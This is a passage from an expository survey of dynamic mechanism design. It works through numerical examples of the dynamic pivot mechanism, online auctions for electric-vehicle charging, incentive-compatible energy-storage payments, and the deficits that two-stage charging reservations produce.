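3. Rᵢ(a) contains δE[W₋ᵢ′], and Mᵢ′ equals W′ − W₋ᵢ′, so the two W₋ᵢ′ terms cancel. What remains is the value of action a to all bidders this period, plus δE[W′], minus W₋ᵢ.
4. The platform maximises the first two terms when bidder i is honest, and their maximum is W. No report can therefore give the bidder more than W − W₋ᵢ.
5. An honest report gives exactly that amount, which is Mᵢ.

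As in the static proof, the bidder wants to maximise the same sum that the platform maximises. The bidder's marginal contribution is never negative, so an honest bidder never expects to gain by leaving, whatever has happened so far.

If bidders do not supply one another, as discharging cars do, the payments are also never negative, so the platform does not run a deficit.

The platform could postpone part of a payment and add interest without changing the payment's present value, but then someone who wanted the facility only once could use it cheaply and leave. Bergemann and Välimäki therefore require that bidders who can no longer affect any decision neither pay nor receive money. They prove that if the set of possible types is rich enough, the dynamic pivot mechanism is the only efficient mechanism that meets this requirement while keeping honesty and participation optimal in every period.

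### Users who learn by trying

Bergemann and Välimäki apply the mechanism to a licence or resource that the platform leases again each period. Bidders learn what it is worth to them only by using it. The platform chooses between giving it to the bidder who seems to value it most now and letting another bidder try it.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, and user A values the facility at 9.5 per period and user B at 5. User C's value is either 10 or 0, with equal probability, and C learns which by using it once. Without A, the platform would let C try first. If C's value is 10, C keeps the facility, for a discounted total of 100. If it is 0, B takes over in the next period, for a total of 45. The average is 72.5, compared with 50 if B used it throughout.

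It is efficient to give the facility to A, who pays (1 − δ)W₋ₐ = 0.1 × 72.5 = 7.25 per period. This is more than either rival expects the current period to be worth, because A also pays for the chance that C's trial would have gone well. The price stays the same while A keeps the facility, even if A's own value changes, because the rivals learn nothing in the meantime.

If A's value were 8, it would be efficient to let C try first, and C would pay 8 for a period it expects to be worth 5. C is willing to do this because it can stop after one period if its value turns out to be 0, and otherwise gains 2 in every period. Its expected gain over time is 6. C bears the cost of the experiment because only C learns from it.

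### When others respond to earlier reports

The proof that honesty is a dominant strategy in a static mechanism can hold the others' reports constant, because they are already fixed when the platform uses a bidder's own report. The others can react to that report if the mechanism is repeated, and a small example shows that honesty is then no longer a dominant strategy.

Two users want the same facility on two evenings. A values each evening at 10, and B values the first at 8 and the second at 1. The first evening's outcome does not affect anyone's value for the second, so the dynamic pivot mechanism is just a second-price auction each evening. Suppose B reports 8 on the first evening. On the second, B reports 20 if A won the first and 0 otherwise.

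If A is honest, it wins the first evening for 8, gains 2, and loses the second. If it reports 7 on the first evening, it loses that evening but wins the second for nothing, gaining 0.9 × 10 = 9. A therefore does better by lying. Keeping the reports secret would not help, because B can see who used the facility.

B would lose money by carrying out its threat, since it would pay 10 for an evening worth 1. But a dominant strategy must be optimal even against foolish strategies. The dynamic proof fails at its first step here, because A's future payoff equals its marginal contribution only if B reports honestly.

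Bergemann and Välimäki call the weaker guarantee periodic ex post incentive compatibility. If the others report honestly, a bidder does best in each period by reporting honestly too, whatever the others' current types and whatever has happened before.

The word "periodic" adds another limit. *Dynamic Mechanism Design*, a 2017 survey by Bergemann and Välimäki, gives an example that helps explain it. Suppose the facility can take only one booking, today or tomorrow. The booking is worth 5 to A on either day. B will learn tomorrow whether it is worth 10 or 0, which are equally likely. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting has an expected value of 0.9 × 7.5 = 6.75, while booking either user today has an expected value of 5. The platform therefore waits, and each user pays 0.50 for delaying the other.

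If the booking turns out to be worth 10 to B, B gets it and A has paid 0.50 for nothing. A would have done better to report no interest, but its honest report was optimal when A made it, with an expected gain of 1.75. The guarantee covers what bidders know in the current period, not what they learn later. For the same reason, participation is worthwhile in expectation but can still leave a bidder with a loss.

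Honest reporting remains a dominant strategy if each user reports only once and later events cannot change its payoff. *A Dynamic Mechanism Design for Scheduling with Different Use Lengths* (Sano 2015) studies facilities such as conference halls, where users arrive over time and may need several consecutive days. Each user reports a value and a length of stay on arrival and signs a single contract. Suppose A wants a hall today and tomorrow for 10, B wants it today for 4, and tomorrow's newcomer will value one day at 5 on average. If the discount factor is 0.9 and later days do not matter, A wins and pays 4 + 0.9 × 5 = 8.50. The newcomer's report tomorrow cannot change that price. Sano proves that honest reporting is a dominant strategy in this mechanism, but assumes that users do not manipulate their arrival times.

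### Balancing the budget

The platform could also keep users' reports honest by paying each user the others' total value, but in the three-user example this would cost it 35.66, twice the value of the tasks. In *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism*, Athey and Segal (2013) start from such payments and then find a way for the participants to fund them.

The solution pays each participant for the change that its latest report makes to the others' expected future value. Suppose A and B share a facility and B expects to gain 4 from it. If A reports that its own task has become urgent, and this lowers B's expected gain to 1, A pays B 3. If A reports that it no longer needs the facility, and this raises B's expected gain to 7, B pays A 3. With more than two participants, each funds the payment to one other participant, so the payments always sum to zero.

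If A's two possible reports are equally likely, B can't expect to profit from these transfers by lying beforehand about how much it expects to gain. The transfer depends only on the change from what everyone expected, so it averages zero from any starting point. Older budget-balanced mechanisms take an average over the types that participants might have had at the outset. That average stops working once a participant has seen some of the others' reports, because the participant then has information that the average doesn't take into account.

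Athey and Segal's argument requires participants' private information to be independent. Their budget-balanced mechanism also has a weaker guarantee than the dynamic pivot mechanism, because honesty is best on average over the others' types but not necessarily for each combination of current types. Participants may also want to leave when they owe money. Athey and Segal show that the mechanism can enforce itself if participants are patient enough and their types move among a finite number of recurring states. Someone who owes money today then has enough to gain from staying.

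Cavallo, Parkes and Singh proposed two further payment schemes in 2006. According to Bergemann and Välimäki, the first pays each participant the others' total value, so participants never want to leave, but it costs the platform a lot of money. The second charges participants for their effect on others, as a Clarke payment does, but guarantees only that they expect to gain when they join. In both schemes, reporting honestly is a participant's best choice given what they expect about the others. The dynamic pivot mechanism offers the stronger periodic guarantee and makes participation worthwhile in every period.

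*Efficient Mechanisms with Dynamic Populations and Dynamic Types* (Cavallo, Parkes and Singh, 2009) is about participants whose types change and who are sometimes unreachable. For example, a driver on the road may learn that tomorrow's trip is off but be unable to tell the charging station until the car is plugged in. Bergemann and Välimäki model arrivals and departures by giving absent bidders a type with zero value for every allocation. A bidder who pretends to be absent is then misreporting its type, which the proof covers as long as the platform knows how likely arrivals are.

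### Arriving late on purpose

Without such probabilities, a platform cannot calculate how much a user's presence reduces the value left for those who have not yet arrived. *Online Mechanisms* (Parkes, 2007) shows how holding a second-price auction in each period can go wrong. In its example, an ice-cream seller makes one cone in each of two hours, and a cone melts if nobody buys it. Two buyers are present for both hours, and one values a cone at 100 and the other at 80. A third buyer is present only for the second hour and values a cone at 60.

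If all three are honest, the first buyer wins the first cone for 80 and gains 20. If that buyer instead arrives an hour late, the second buyer gets the first cone for nothing, and the first buyer gets the second cone for 60 and gains 40. Buyers can therefore influence whom they compete against by choosing when to arrive.

Parkes keeps the rule that the highest bidder wins each period but charges each winner the lowest bid with which they would have won at any time during their reported stay. Both early buyers now pay 60, regardless of when they get their cone. Since a shorter stay never lowers this price, nobody gains by arriving late or leaving early. Honest reporting is a dominant strategy if buyers cannot claim to arrive earlier or leave later than they do.

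The first restriction is natural, because people cannot bid before they know that they want something. The second requires the platform to hold back what it allocates until the departure time that the user reported. A computing service can run a job early and keep the result until then. A charging station can make drivers leave their cars plugged in, but it cannot easily hold back energy already in the battery.

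Serving the highest bidder in each period, without considering later periods, can waste value. Suppose one user values a slot at 10 and can use either of two slots, while another values a slot at 9.90 and can use only the first. The platform gives the first slot to the first user and has nobody left for the second. It achieves a total value of 10 out of a possible 19.90.

Parkes proves that the auction always achieves at least half of the best possible total value. Whenever the best schedule serves a user whom the auction leaves out, the auction has given that slot to someone who values it at least as much. The combined value of these left-out users is therefore no more than that of the winners. An online method that ignores incentives can guarantee about 62%, but no deterministic truthful auction that leaves honest users no worse off for taking part can guarantee more than half. If users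 could also claim any departure time, such an auction could not guarantee any fixed share.

These are worst-case figures, and a typical day may be much better. Without a forecast, the platform can protect honest users in every possible future, but the total value it can guarantee may be only half of what perfect foresight would allow.

### Charging without a forecast of demand

*An Online Mechanism for Multi-Unit Demand* (Robu, Gerding and colleagues, 2013) adapts this approach to plug-in hybrid cars. Drivers report a value for each unit of energy, and they report their arrival and departure by plugging in and unplugging. They can plug in late or unplug early, but they cannot plug in a car before it arrives. Each additional unit is worth no more than the one before, because the driver is less likely to use it and can always burn petrol instead. This assumption does not hold for a fully electric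 car that needs a minimum charge to get home.

Drivers who want several units create a new problem. In one of Robu and colleagues' examples, a station can supply one unit in each of two periods. Driver 1 is present in both periods and values a first unit at 10 and a second at 4. Driver 2 is present only in the first period and values a unit at 5. Driver 3 arrives in the second period and values a unit at 2. If the station supplied the highest bidder in each period, driver 1 would get both units.

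No payment rule makes this allocation truthful. Driver 1 could get one unit by outbidding driver 3, so one unit can cost at most 2. Getting both units requires outbidding both rivals, so the two together must cost at least 2 + 5 = 7. Driver 1 therefore gains at least 8 from one unit and at most 7 from two, and would rather have one.

Robu and colleagues therefore cancel the second unit, which is worth 4 to driver 1 but would cost another 5. The station can leave the unit unused from the start, or charge the car and remove the energy before the driver leaves. Either way, driver 1 pays 2 for one unit and driver 3 gets nothing. The total value is 10. It would have been 14 without the cancellation, and 15 if the operator had known to give the first unit to driver 2 and the second to driver 1.

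Honesty is a dominant strategy with either method. Taking energy back on departure generally requires fewer cancellations and guarantees at least half of the best possible value, a stronger guarantee than immediate cancellation provides. In simulations with data from a British trial of electric cars, the mechanism supported 50% more vehicles than a simple random allocation at the same fuel cost. It did only slightly worse than scheduling methods that assume drivers are honest. The worst case is therefore a poor guide to ordinary performance. Discharging a car just before its owner drives away may, however, be hard to explain to the owner.

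Hayakawa, Gerding and colleagues (2018), in *Price-based Online Mechanisms for Settings with Uncertain Future Procurement Costs*, avoid cancellations by setting prices before allocating electricity. They study demand response, in which electricity users shift their consumption to suit the available supply. The platform quotes each electric-car driver a price for every quantity. The price may depend on other drivers and on the cost of energy, but not on the driver's own stated values, and the driver cannot lower it by arriving later, leaving earlier or accepting a slower charging speed. The driver receives the quantity whose value most exceeds its price, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

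The simplest version serves drivers in order of arrival and fixes each driver's prices when they arrive. Two others update the prices as more drivers arrive and the actual cost of energy becomes known. Prices may only go down, so the platform never has to take back energy that a driver has already accepted. All three versions use estimates or upper limits for future energy costs, but none predicts how many drivers will come.

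With costs this uncertain, no mechanism can guarantee any fixed share of the best possible value. Suppose a driver values two units at 10 and one unit alone at 0. The first unit costs 4 now, and the second will cost an unknown amount, up to 10, in the next period. If the platform buys the first unit and the second turns out to cost 8, supplying both loses 2. If it does not buy the first unit and the second would have cost only 3, it misses a gain of 3.

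Hayakawa and colleagues simulated up to 100 drivers, with travel patterns from a survey of 340 people in Nagoya. The best version charges each driver an estimate of the costs they impose on others, much like a Clarke payment. It achieved over 80% of the value possible with perfect foresight, both when energy costs were fairly predictable and when they were more uncertain and rose with demand. But it can run a deficit, and it performed poorly when supply was very tight. Serving drivers in order of arrival worked better in that case.

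### Learning the payments as the market runs

The dynamic pivot mechanism avoids these efficiency losses, but it needs the right probabilities. If the platform misjudges how the facility's users will behave next month, it may choose the wrong action today and charge the wrong price for it. *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Sequential Auctions under Unknown Environments* (Leon and Etesami, 2025) studies a seller that must learn these probabilities, and what outcomes are worth to bidders, while running the auctions.

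In this model, the market moves among a finite number of states, and each bidder's value depends on the current state and the allocation. Bidders care about their average payoff over an unlimited number of rounds. If the seller knows how the market behaves, a version of VCG is efficient, truthful and individually rational. If not, the seller estimates the missing information from experience and updates its allocation rule and prices at increasingly long intervals. After each update, it waits for the market to settle before collecting new data.

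VCG payments are particularly hard to learn because each bidder's payment depends on how the others would have fared without that bidder, and the seller never runs the market that way. Leon and Etesami's algorithm therefore keeps some randomness in its allocations, so that it observes enough of the market to estimate these outcomes. A dishonest bidder can also steer the market into a bad state, and many rounds may pass before the algorithm detects this and recovers. Earlier work on learning dynamic VCG payments avoided this difficulty by assuming that the market returns to its starting point after each round or group of rounds.

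Leon and Etesami prove that, with high probability, the average shortfall per round in total value, the seller's payoff and the bidders' payoffs approaches an arbitrarily small amount as the auctions continue. The mechanism also becomes approximately efficient, truthful and individually rational in the long run. The error bounds are weaker in the early rounds, and a small average error can still matter to a regular bidder. When values range from 0 to 1, a bidder who gains 0.01 per round by lying gains 100 over 10,000 rounds.

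The proof also assumes that every action can take the market from any state to any other in a single round, with probability at least α, for some fixed α above zero. Few of the markets considered here meet this condition. A large battery cannot go from empty to full in half an hour, and in the facility with three tasks, a completed task stays completed. The condition also becomes harder to meet as the model grows more detailed. The probabilities of moving to each state add up to 1, so α can be at most 0.001 in a market with 1,000 states.

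## Car batteries whose departure times are uncertain

The dynamic pivot mechanism requires the platform to know how likely future events are, but often only the driver knows how likely a car is to leave early. *An Efficient and Incentive-Compatible Mechanism for Energy Storage Markets* (Satchidanandan and Dahleh, 2020) therefore has each driver report, the day before, how likely the car is to leave at each time. On the day itself, the driver reports when it will actually leave. Drivers can lie in either report.

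### One car and two periods

In Satchidanandan and Dahleh's example, the platform has to supply one unit of energy in period 2 and none in period 1. Its main generator is slow, so the platform must choose between two plans the day before:

- Run the generator in period 2, at a cost of 2.
- Run it in period 1 at no cost and store the unit in a parked car until period 2. If the car leaves after period 1, it takes the unit with it, and the platform has to buy another from a reserve generator for 11.

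The car's owner values a unit of charge at 1, so an early departure has a net cost of 11 − 1 = 10. If p is the chance that the car has to leave early, storage has an expected cost of 10p. The platform should use the car only if 10p is less than 2, so p must be below 0.2.

Suppose first that the platform pays the owner nothing. If p is 0.21, an honest owner gets nothing, because the platform doesn't use the car. By reporting 0.19, the owner gets a free unit of charge on 21% of days, worth 0.21 a day on average. This false report raises the system's expected cost from 2 to 2.1.

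If p is 0.19, the owner can report it honestly and then leave early every day, even when there is no need to. The owner's average gain rises from 0.19 to 1, and the system's cost rises from 1.9 to 10. In both cases, the platform would have done better to ignore the car.

### Why a day-ahead payment stops neither lie

The owner reports a probability p̂ of leaving early. Without the car, the platform's cost is 2. With it, the platform expects to spend 11p̂ on reserve energy. If the platform uses the car, a Clarke payment to the owner calculated the day before is therefore 2 − 11p̂. If the owner reports 0.19, the payment is −0.09, so the owner pays 0.09 for the chance of leaving with a free unit.

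Both lies are still profitable. An owner with p = 0.21 who reports 0.19 gains 0.21 − 0.09 = 0.12 on average, but would gain nothing by reporting honestly. An owner with p = 0.19 gains 0.10 by leaving early only when necessary and 0.91 by always leaving early. An owner could also report a probability close to zero, collect almost 2, and still leave with the unit, for a gain of almost 3.

The general proof doesn't apply because it assumes that a bidder's type affects the others only through the schedule. Here, even when the plan is fixed, the car's true probability also determines how often the platform needs the reserve generator. The owner pays for an expected cost of 11p̂ but imposes an expected cost of 11p. The mechanism had a similar weakness in the example of the two traders with private forecasts.

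The platform could not detect the lie by watching what the car does that day, because an early departure has a 19% chance if the report of 0.19 is true and a 21% chance if the true probability is 0.21. The platform also cannot see whether a driver who left early had to go or chose to.

### Settling up at the end of the day

Satchidanandan and Dahleh keep the day-ahead payment and add a settlement with two parts. The first part pays the owner for the energy that the platform expected the car to take away, minus the energy it did take. If the owner reports 0.19, the expected amount is 0.19 units. An owner who stays receives 0.19, and one who leaves early pays 1 − 0.19 = 0.81.

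After the day-ahead charge of 0.09, an owner who stays has a profit of 0.10, and one who leaves early has the same profit, 1 − 0.09 − 0.81 = 0.10. An owner therefore no longer gains by leaving early on purpose.

But the owner's profit is now 2 − 10p̂ whatever the car does, so the owner would like to report a chance of zero and collect 2 every day. The second part of the settlement deals with this by comparing the car's record with the report. On day l, for each possible departure time t, the platform calculates

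gap = share of the first l days on which the car left at t − reported probability of t.

If any gap is at least as large as a tolerance r(l), in either direction, the owner pays a penalty J(l) that day. The tolerance and the penalty have to satisfy three conditions:

- r(l) ≥ √(γ ln l / l) from some day onwards, where γ is a constant greater than ½.
- r(l) approaches zero as the days go by.
- J(l)/l grows without limit.

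The first condition protects honest owners. Their observed shares fluctuate around the true probabilities, and the fluctuations shrink in proportion to 1/√l. The tolerance shrinks slightly more slowly, so with probability one an honest owner breaches it on only finitely many days. If it shrank at the same rate, an honest owner would face a roughly constant chance of a penalty every day. The other two conditions ensure that a permanent mismatch eventually leads to penalties, and that an owner who keeps breaching the tolerance pays an infinite average penalty.

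An owner who understates the chance of leaving early must therefore leave early less often than they need to. If the true chance is 0.21 and the owner reports 0.19, the car has to stay past its real deadline on at least 2% of days. The lie earns 0.10 a day, so the owner loses by lying if each missed deadline costs them more than 5.

A cost of 10, which is also the net cost of an early departure, is enough to rule out every lie of this kind in the example. The owner's profit is 2 minus the total cost, including the owner's inconvenience, so if an owner minded missing a deadline less than this, a profitable lie would reduce that total.

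Overstating the chance of leaving early does not help the owner either. If the true chance is 0.10 and the owner reports 0.15, the car has to leave early unnecessarily on 5% of days. The settlement takes back the value of the extra energy, and the owner's profit falls from 1 to 0.50.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem judges each strategy by its long-run payoff,

U = lim inf (1/L) Σ (payment on day l − owner's cost on day l),

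where the sum runs over the first L days and L goes to infinity. The lower limit, lim inf, covers cases where the average never settles down. If missing a deadline is costly enough, four statements hold with probability one:

1. Honest reports of the probabilities and of each day's departure time give an owner a long-run payoff at least as high as any other strategy, whatever the other owners report and whenever they leave.
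2. Suppose that any false distribution would change the lowest expected cost for at least some reports by the others. Then any dominant strategy reports the true distribution, and reports the true departure time on all but a vanishing share of days.
3. An honest owner's long-run payoff is never negative.
4. If the condition in statement 2 holds for every owner and all of them play dominant strategies, the long-run average cost equals the lowest expected cost under the true distributions.

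The condition in statement 2 fails in the one-car example. An owner with a chance of 0.3 loses nothing by reporting 0.4, because the platform would not use the car in either case.

The theorem relies on strong assumptions about drivers and demand:

- Each car's departure times are independent draws from the same distribution every day.
- Different cars' departure times are independent of each other.
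- Every departure time has at least some minimum probability.
- Demand is the same every day, and the platform knows it in advance.
- Drivers learn their departure time at the start of the day and must stay until the time they report. Apart from the cost of missing a deadline, they care only about money and the charge they leave with.

Owners must also know their own probabilities, because the test treats an honest misjudgement the same as a lie. The Caltech drivers estimated their own stays poorly, which suggests that owners may not know these probabilities well.

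Departures are not independent across cars if, for example, a snowstorm sends everyone home at once. Suppose two cars each have a 10% chance of leaving early. They both leave early on 1% of days if their departures are independent, but on 10% if the same events cause both. A platform that assumes independence would therefore plan for too few days on which it loses both batteries. An owner's payoff doesn't depend on when other cars actually leave, so this mistake seems likely to harm the plan more than owners' incentive to report honestly. Satchidanandan and Dahleh leave correlated departures to future work.

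They also simulated a small system with five periods and 10 kWh batteries. The expected cost of meeting demand fell almost linearly as they added cars, and it fell further when the cars tended to stay longer. Because all the simulated cars report truthfully, the simulation measures the value of storage and does not test the payment rule.

### Short records and changing habits

A gain or loss that lasts for any finite number of days does not affect a long-run average. The smallest tolerance the formula allows is about 24 percentage points after 30 days and 9 points after a year. It takes about 11,700 days, or 32 years, to shrink to 2 points, the difference between 0.19 and 0.21. An owner could therefore tell this lie for years without a penalty, earning 0.10 a day and never missing a deadline.

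Honest owners also risk being penalized in the early days. An honest owner who is equally likely to leave in either period has about a 1 in 200 chance of breaching the smallest tolerance on day 30. A penalty of l² grows fast enough to satisfy the theorem, but it comes to 900 that day, while no owner in the example can earn more than 2 a day honestly. The platform could scale the penalty down or widen the tolerance at first, but either change would make it safer to lie in the short run.

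Ball and Kattwinkel (2023), in *Quota Mechanisms*, study a related problem with a finite number of decisions. A quota, such as a mandatory grading curve, limits how often a person can make each report. They derive a bound on the resulting decision errors and show that no mechanism without payments can improve on it. They also measure how sensitive quotas are to mistakes about the underlying distribution. Satchidanandan and Dahleh give no comparable bound for a given number of days.

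An honest report can become false when the owner's habits change. Suppose an owner correctly reports a chance of 0.19, but a year later a new job raises it to 0.40. If the owner doesn't update the report, the car's average record drifts outside the smallest tolerance about 200 days after the change, and the penalties begin.

Satchidanandan and Dahleh's solution lets owners report a distribution every day and sorts the days into a finite number of bins. All days in a bin have the same reported distributions and the same demand, and the platform keeps a separate record for each bin. This works for recurring patterns, such as workdays and weekends, but each bin gets only part of the data. If five cars switch independently between two equally common patterns, there are 2⁵ = 32 bins, and each receives about 11 days of data a year. The smallest tolerance after 11 days is 33 percentage points.

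Bins do not help when a driver's habits change every month and never repeat. They also do not solve the problem of a driver who works from home for weeks at a time. That driver's long-run probabilities may be stable, but consecutive days are not independent, so the record converges to them more slowly than the tolerance allows for.

In *Restoring Incentive Compatibility in Two-Stage Energy Markets with Prosumers*, Koumpis, Kar and colleagues (2026) use the history of the whole market to judge reports of electricity demand. They forecast the market's imbalance with and without a participant's reports, and base the participant's charge on the difference in accuracy. The platform does not need to meter individual consumption. A larger charge deters more lies, but it also costs honest participants more when their demand differs from the average.

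Evidence from Koumpis and colleagues suggests that false reports may already be a problem. In three European countries, the volume sold in the day-ahead market was persistently below actual consumption, especially in the evening and overnight. The researchers attribute the gap to participants who understate their demand because they also sell energy in the real-time market, where shortages raise the price. However, purchases through other contracts could explain part of the gap.

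### Billing for the actual cost

In *Truthful Production Uncertainty in Electricity Markets*, Singhal, Mitridati and Romao (2026) propose a mechanism that needs no long record because it settles each day at its actual cost. They point out that the charge proposed by Koumpis and colleagues requires a stable group of participants. Their own mechanism is for producers such as wind farms, which know more than the platform about how uncertain their output is.

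The day before, each producer reports a probability distribution over its baseline output, the cost of producing less than this, and the cost of producing more. The platform decides which producers to accept, how much firm power to buy, and how much reserve capacity to book. On the day, producers report the actual values. The platform then sets their output and uses the reserve if necessary.

There is a VCG payment at each stage. Let F be the cost of the platform's day-ahead decisions, and let S be the cost on the day to the platform and the other producers. A subscript −i marks what these costs would have been without producer i. The payments are

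day-ahead payment = F₋ᵢ − F,

real-time payment = S₋ᵢ − S.

As with the ordinary Clarke payment, a producer's profit is the total saving that its presence brings.

The same payments work for the parked car. Using the car saves the platform 2 the day before, so the owner receives 2. If the car stays, there is no further payment. If it leaves early, the owner pays the 11 that the reserve energy costs and keeps a unit worth 1, for a total of 2 − 11 + 1 = −8. The charge of 11 acts as a default penalty. The table compares the owner's profit under the three payment rules when the reported chance is 0.19.

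| | Day-ahead payment only | With Satchidanandan and Dahleh's settlement, before penalties | With Singhal and colleagues' payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car stays | −0.09 | 0.10 | 2 |
| Car leaves early | 0.91 | 0.10 | −8 |
| Average if p is 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With Singhal and colleagues' payments, neither lie benefits the owner, even on a single day. An owner who could stay would lose 10 by leaving. An owner whose chance is 0.21 but who reports 0.19 expects to lose 0.10, while an honest report gives zero.

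The drawback is that the owner bears all the risk. An honest owner whose car has a 0.19 chance of leaving loses 8 on about one day in five, while the platform's total spending is always 2. Under Satchidanandan and Dahleh's settlement, the owner earns 0.10 every day before penalties, and the platform spends 0.10 if the car stays and 10.10 if it leaves. A platform with many cars can probably bear that risk more easily than a commuter can. Singhal and colleagues prove only that producers who report their distributions honestly don't lose on average.

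In a test of the mechanism, five producers each had an expected output of 20 MWh, and demand was 100 MWh. Each producer's average profit was highest when it reported its true variance. The platform turned down the least predictable producer, whose output had a standard deviation of 32 MWh, and bought 19 MWh of firm power instead. The average cost was €416, compared with €471 when the platform had to guess the producers' variance and guessed too low, and €1,162 when it guessed too high.

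The last two figures are hard to reconcile. Both plans accept all five producers and buy no firm power. They differ only in whether they book 8 or 35 MWh of reserve capacity, at €10 per MWh. The extra 27 MWh costs €270 and can only reduce costs on the day. If the producers were the same under both plans, the larger reserve should add at most €270 to the total, not €691. The mechanism may be better than current practice, but these figures don't establish by how much.

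### When another car's report and behaviour do not match

Singhal and colleagues' mechanism guarantees sequential ex post incentive compatibility, a concept they take from *Stochastic Mechanism Design* by Ieong, So and Sundararajan. Reporting honestly is a dominant strategy on the day itself, but on the day before, it maximises a producer's expected payoff only if the others also report honestly, much as in the dynamic pivot mechanism.

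Ieong and colleagues attribute the weakness to participants who report one distribution and then behave according to another. Suppose the platform can store its unit in either of two cars. Car A has a 10% chance of leaving early, and car B's owner reports a 5% chance, so the platform chooses B. If B's report is true, A's owner would lose 0.50 on average by claiming 2% and being chosen instead.

But suppose B in fact always leaves early when it holds the unit. If A's owner is honest, the platform still chooses B, and A's owner earns nothing. If A's owner claims 2%, the platform uses A and avoids the net cost of 10 that using B would certainly bring. A's owner earns 10 when A stays and nothing when it leaves, or 9 on average. The false report makes up for the platform's mistaken belief about B, and the platform pays A's owner for the saving.

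Ieong and colleagues prove that in one two-person problem, no efficient mechanism can make honesty a dominant strategy if participants never receive money and honest ones never expect to lose by taking part at either stage. Singhal and colleagues make the broader claim that honesty can't be made dominant in their two-stage market. The theorem alone doesn't establish this, because electricity producers do receive money.

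Satchidanandan and Dahleh's mechanism avoids the problem because A's payment depends on the probabilities B's owner reports, not on when B leaves. The platform bears the cost of B's behaviour until the penalties take effect. This gives a dominant strategy, but only for payoffs averaged over an unlimited number of days.

A later paper, *Incentive Compatibility in Two-Stage Repeated Stochastic Games* (Satchidanandan and Dahleh, 2022), extends the approach to a broader class of two-stage decisions. In this class, participants might gain by coordinating their reports, even if each person's reports have the right frequencies. The platform therefore also checks whether a participant's reports coincide with particular reports by the others more or less often than they would if they were independent. Honesty is then a participant's best strategy as long as nobody else follows a strategy that could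 drive their own average payoff to minus infinity. Satchidanandan and Dahleh consider this a mild assumption, because few people would knowingly bankrupt themselves. But losses over any finite number of days are finite, so the assumption rules out very little of what a participant might do in the first month or year.

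## Day-ahead charging reservations that are traded again on the day

Drivers who are unsure of tomorrow's needs may still want a guaranteed place to charge. *Two-Stage Mechanism Design for Electric Vehicle Charging with Day-Ahead Reservations* (Su, Ju and colleagues, 2025) studies a station where drivers reserve charging sessions the day before and can exchange them once they know what they need. VCG can manage these exchanges truthfully and efficiently while honouring every reservation, but the operator may have to pay out more than it takes in. Su and colleagues prove that no other mechanism with these properties reliably avoids such a deficit, so they propose giving up some efficiency.

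### Reserving first and exchanging later

The station has several charging ports and divides the day into slots. A session is a run of consecutive slots, and each driver has a value for every possible session. The day before, drivers know only how likely different values are. They submit bids, and the operator assigns sessions and sets payments. On the day, drivers learn their actual values and bid again. The second assignment replaces the first, but each driver owes the sum of both payments.

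Let r be the session that driver i reserved and x the one it finally gets. If pᵢ is the payment on the day, the mechanism is reservation-aware when an honest driver always has

vᵢ(x) − pᵢ ≥ vᵢ(r).

A driver can therefore always keep the reserved session at no extra charge, or do at least as well by exchanging it. This comparison leaves out the day-ahead payment because the driver owes it either way. Because the payment is left out, reservation awareness does not imply individual rationality. A driver who paid 2 for a session that turns out to be worth 1 loses 1, even if the operator honours the reservation.

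Su and colleagues define truthfulness only for the second stage. Honest bidding on the day must be a dominant strategy, whatever happened the day before. Budget balance covers both stages and must hold for every possible combination of values, not just on average.

### Reservations as property

An ordinary VCG auction on the day would ignore the reservations. It would calculate the loss that driver i's presence causes the other drivers as if they could use i's slot in i's absence. Su and colleagues instead treat the reservation as i's property, so the others cannot use the slot if i leaves. The payment is still Aᵢ − Oᵢ(x*), but Aᵢ is now the most that the others could achieve without driver i or i's slot.

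Driver i's report on the day does not affect Aᵢ, so the general proof of truthfulness still applies. The rule is also reservation-aware, because the operator can always leave driver i with session r and let the others make the best use of the rest. An honest bidder does not lose by taking part in an ordinary VCG mechanism for the same reason.

Suppose there is one port and one slot, which driver 1 has reserved at a price of 2. On the day, the slot is worth 7 to driver 1, and driver 2 arrives and values it at 10. Efficiency requires that driver 2 get it. Without driver 1 and its slot, driver 2 would have nothing, so driver 1 pays 0 − 10 = −10, meaning it receives 10. Without driver 2, driver 1 would keep a slot worth 7, so driver 2 pays 7.

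| | Day-ahead payment | Same-day payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 | 2 | −10 | −8 |
| Driver 2 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Operator's income | 2 | −3 | −1 |

Moving the slot from driver 1, who values it at 7, to driver 2, who values it at 10, creates a gain of 3. VCG gives each driver the whole gain because the exchange could not happen without either of them. Driver 1 therefore receives 10 and driver 2 pays 7. The operator has to fund the difference of 3, and the reservation fee covers 2 of that.

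The rule also attracts people who do not want to charge. If someone without a car had reserved the slot at a price of 2, they would still receive 10 on the day. Driver 2 would pay nothing because nobody else had a use for the slot, so the operator would lose 8. To rule out such speculation, Su and colleagues also consider a "no subsidy" condition, which is stricter than budget balance and does not allow any driver to receive money overall.

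### Why two-sided trade runs a deficit

*When Walras meets Vickrey* (Delacrétaz, Loertscher and Mezzetti, 2022) relates such deficits to market-clearing prices. In the example, any price from 7 to 10 would clear the market, because driver 1 would sell and driver 2 would buy. VCG pays the seller the highest of these prices and charges the buyer the lowest. When the items are identical and each trader buys or sells at most one, the deficit equals the gap between the highest and lowest clearing prices, multiplied by the number of items traded.

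The exchange costs the operator less when other drivers compete for the slot. If a third driver also wants it and values it at 9, a clearing price has to be at least 9 to keep that driver out. Driver 2 then pays 9, and the exchange costs the operator only 1, which the reservation fee more than covers. But a station's same-day market is likely to be thin, because few drivers try to exchange sessions at the same moment.

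Vickrey had already found the same gap in his public marketing agency, which would pay suppliers more on average than the competitive price and charge buyers less. Large traders would get better average prices than small ones, so firms would have a reason to merge. He considered ways to make the scheme cheaper, but they all seemed either to rely on outside information about the right price or to give traders a reason to misreport again, though he did not prove that this was unavoidable.

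Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) studied one buyer and one seller who each privately know what an item is worth to them, where the ranges of their possible values overlap. They proved that, without outside money, no mechanism can ensure that the buyer and seller trade exactly when the buyer values the item more, if honesty must be an equilibrium and neither side may expect to lose by taking part. This is stronger than an impossibility result for dominant strategies, because honesty has to be optimal only on average over the other trader's possible values.

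A seller is tempted to overstate the item's value and a buyer to understate it, so the mechanism has to leave both with enough profit to remove the temptation. As in the proof that VCG payments are unique, efficiency determines how quickly a trader's expected profit must change with its value. The required profits add up to more than the gains from trade.

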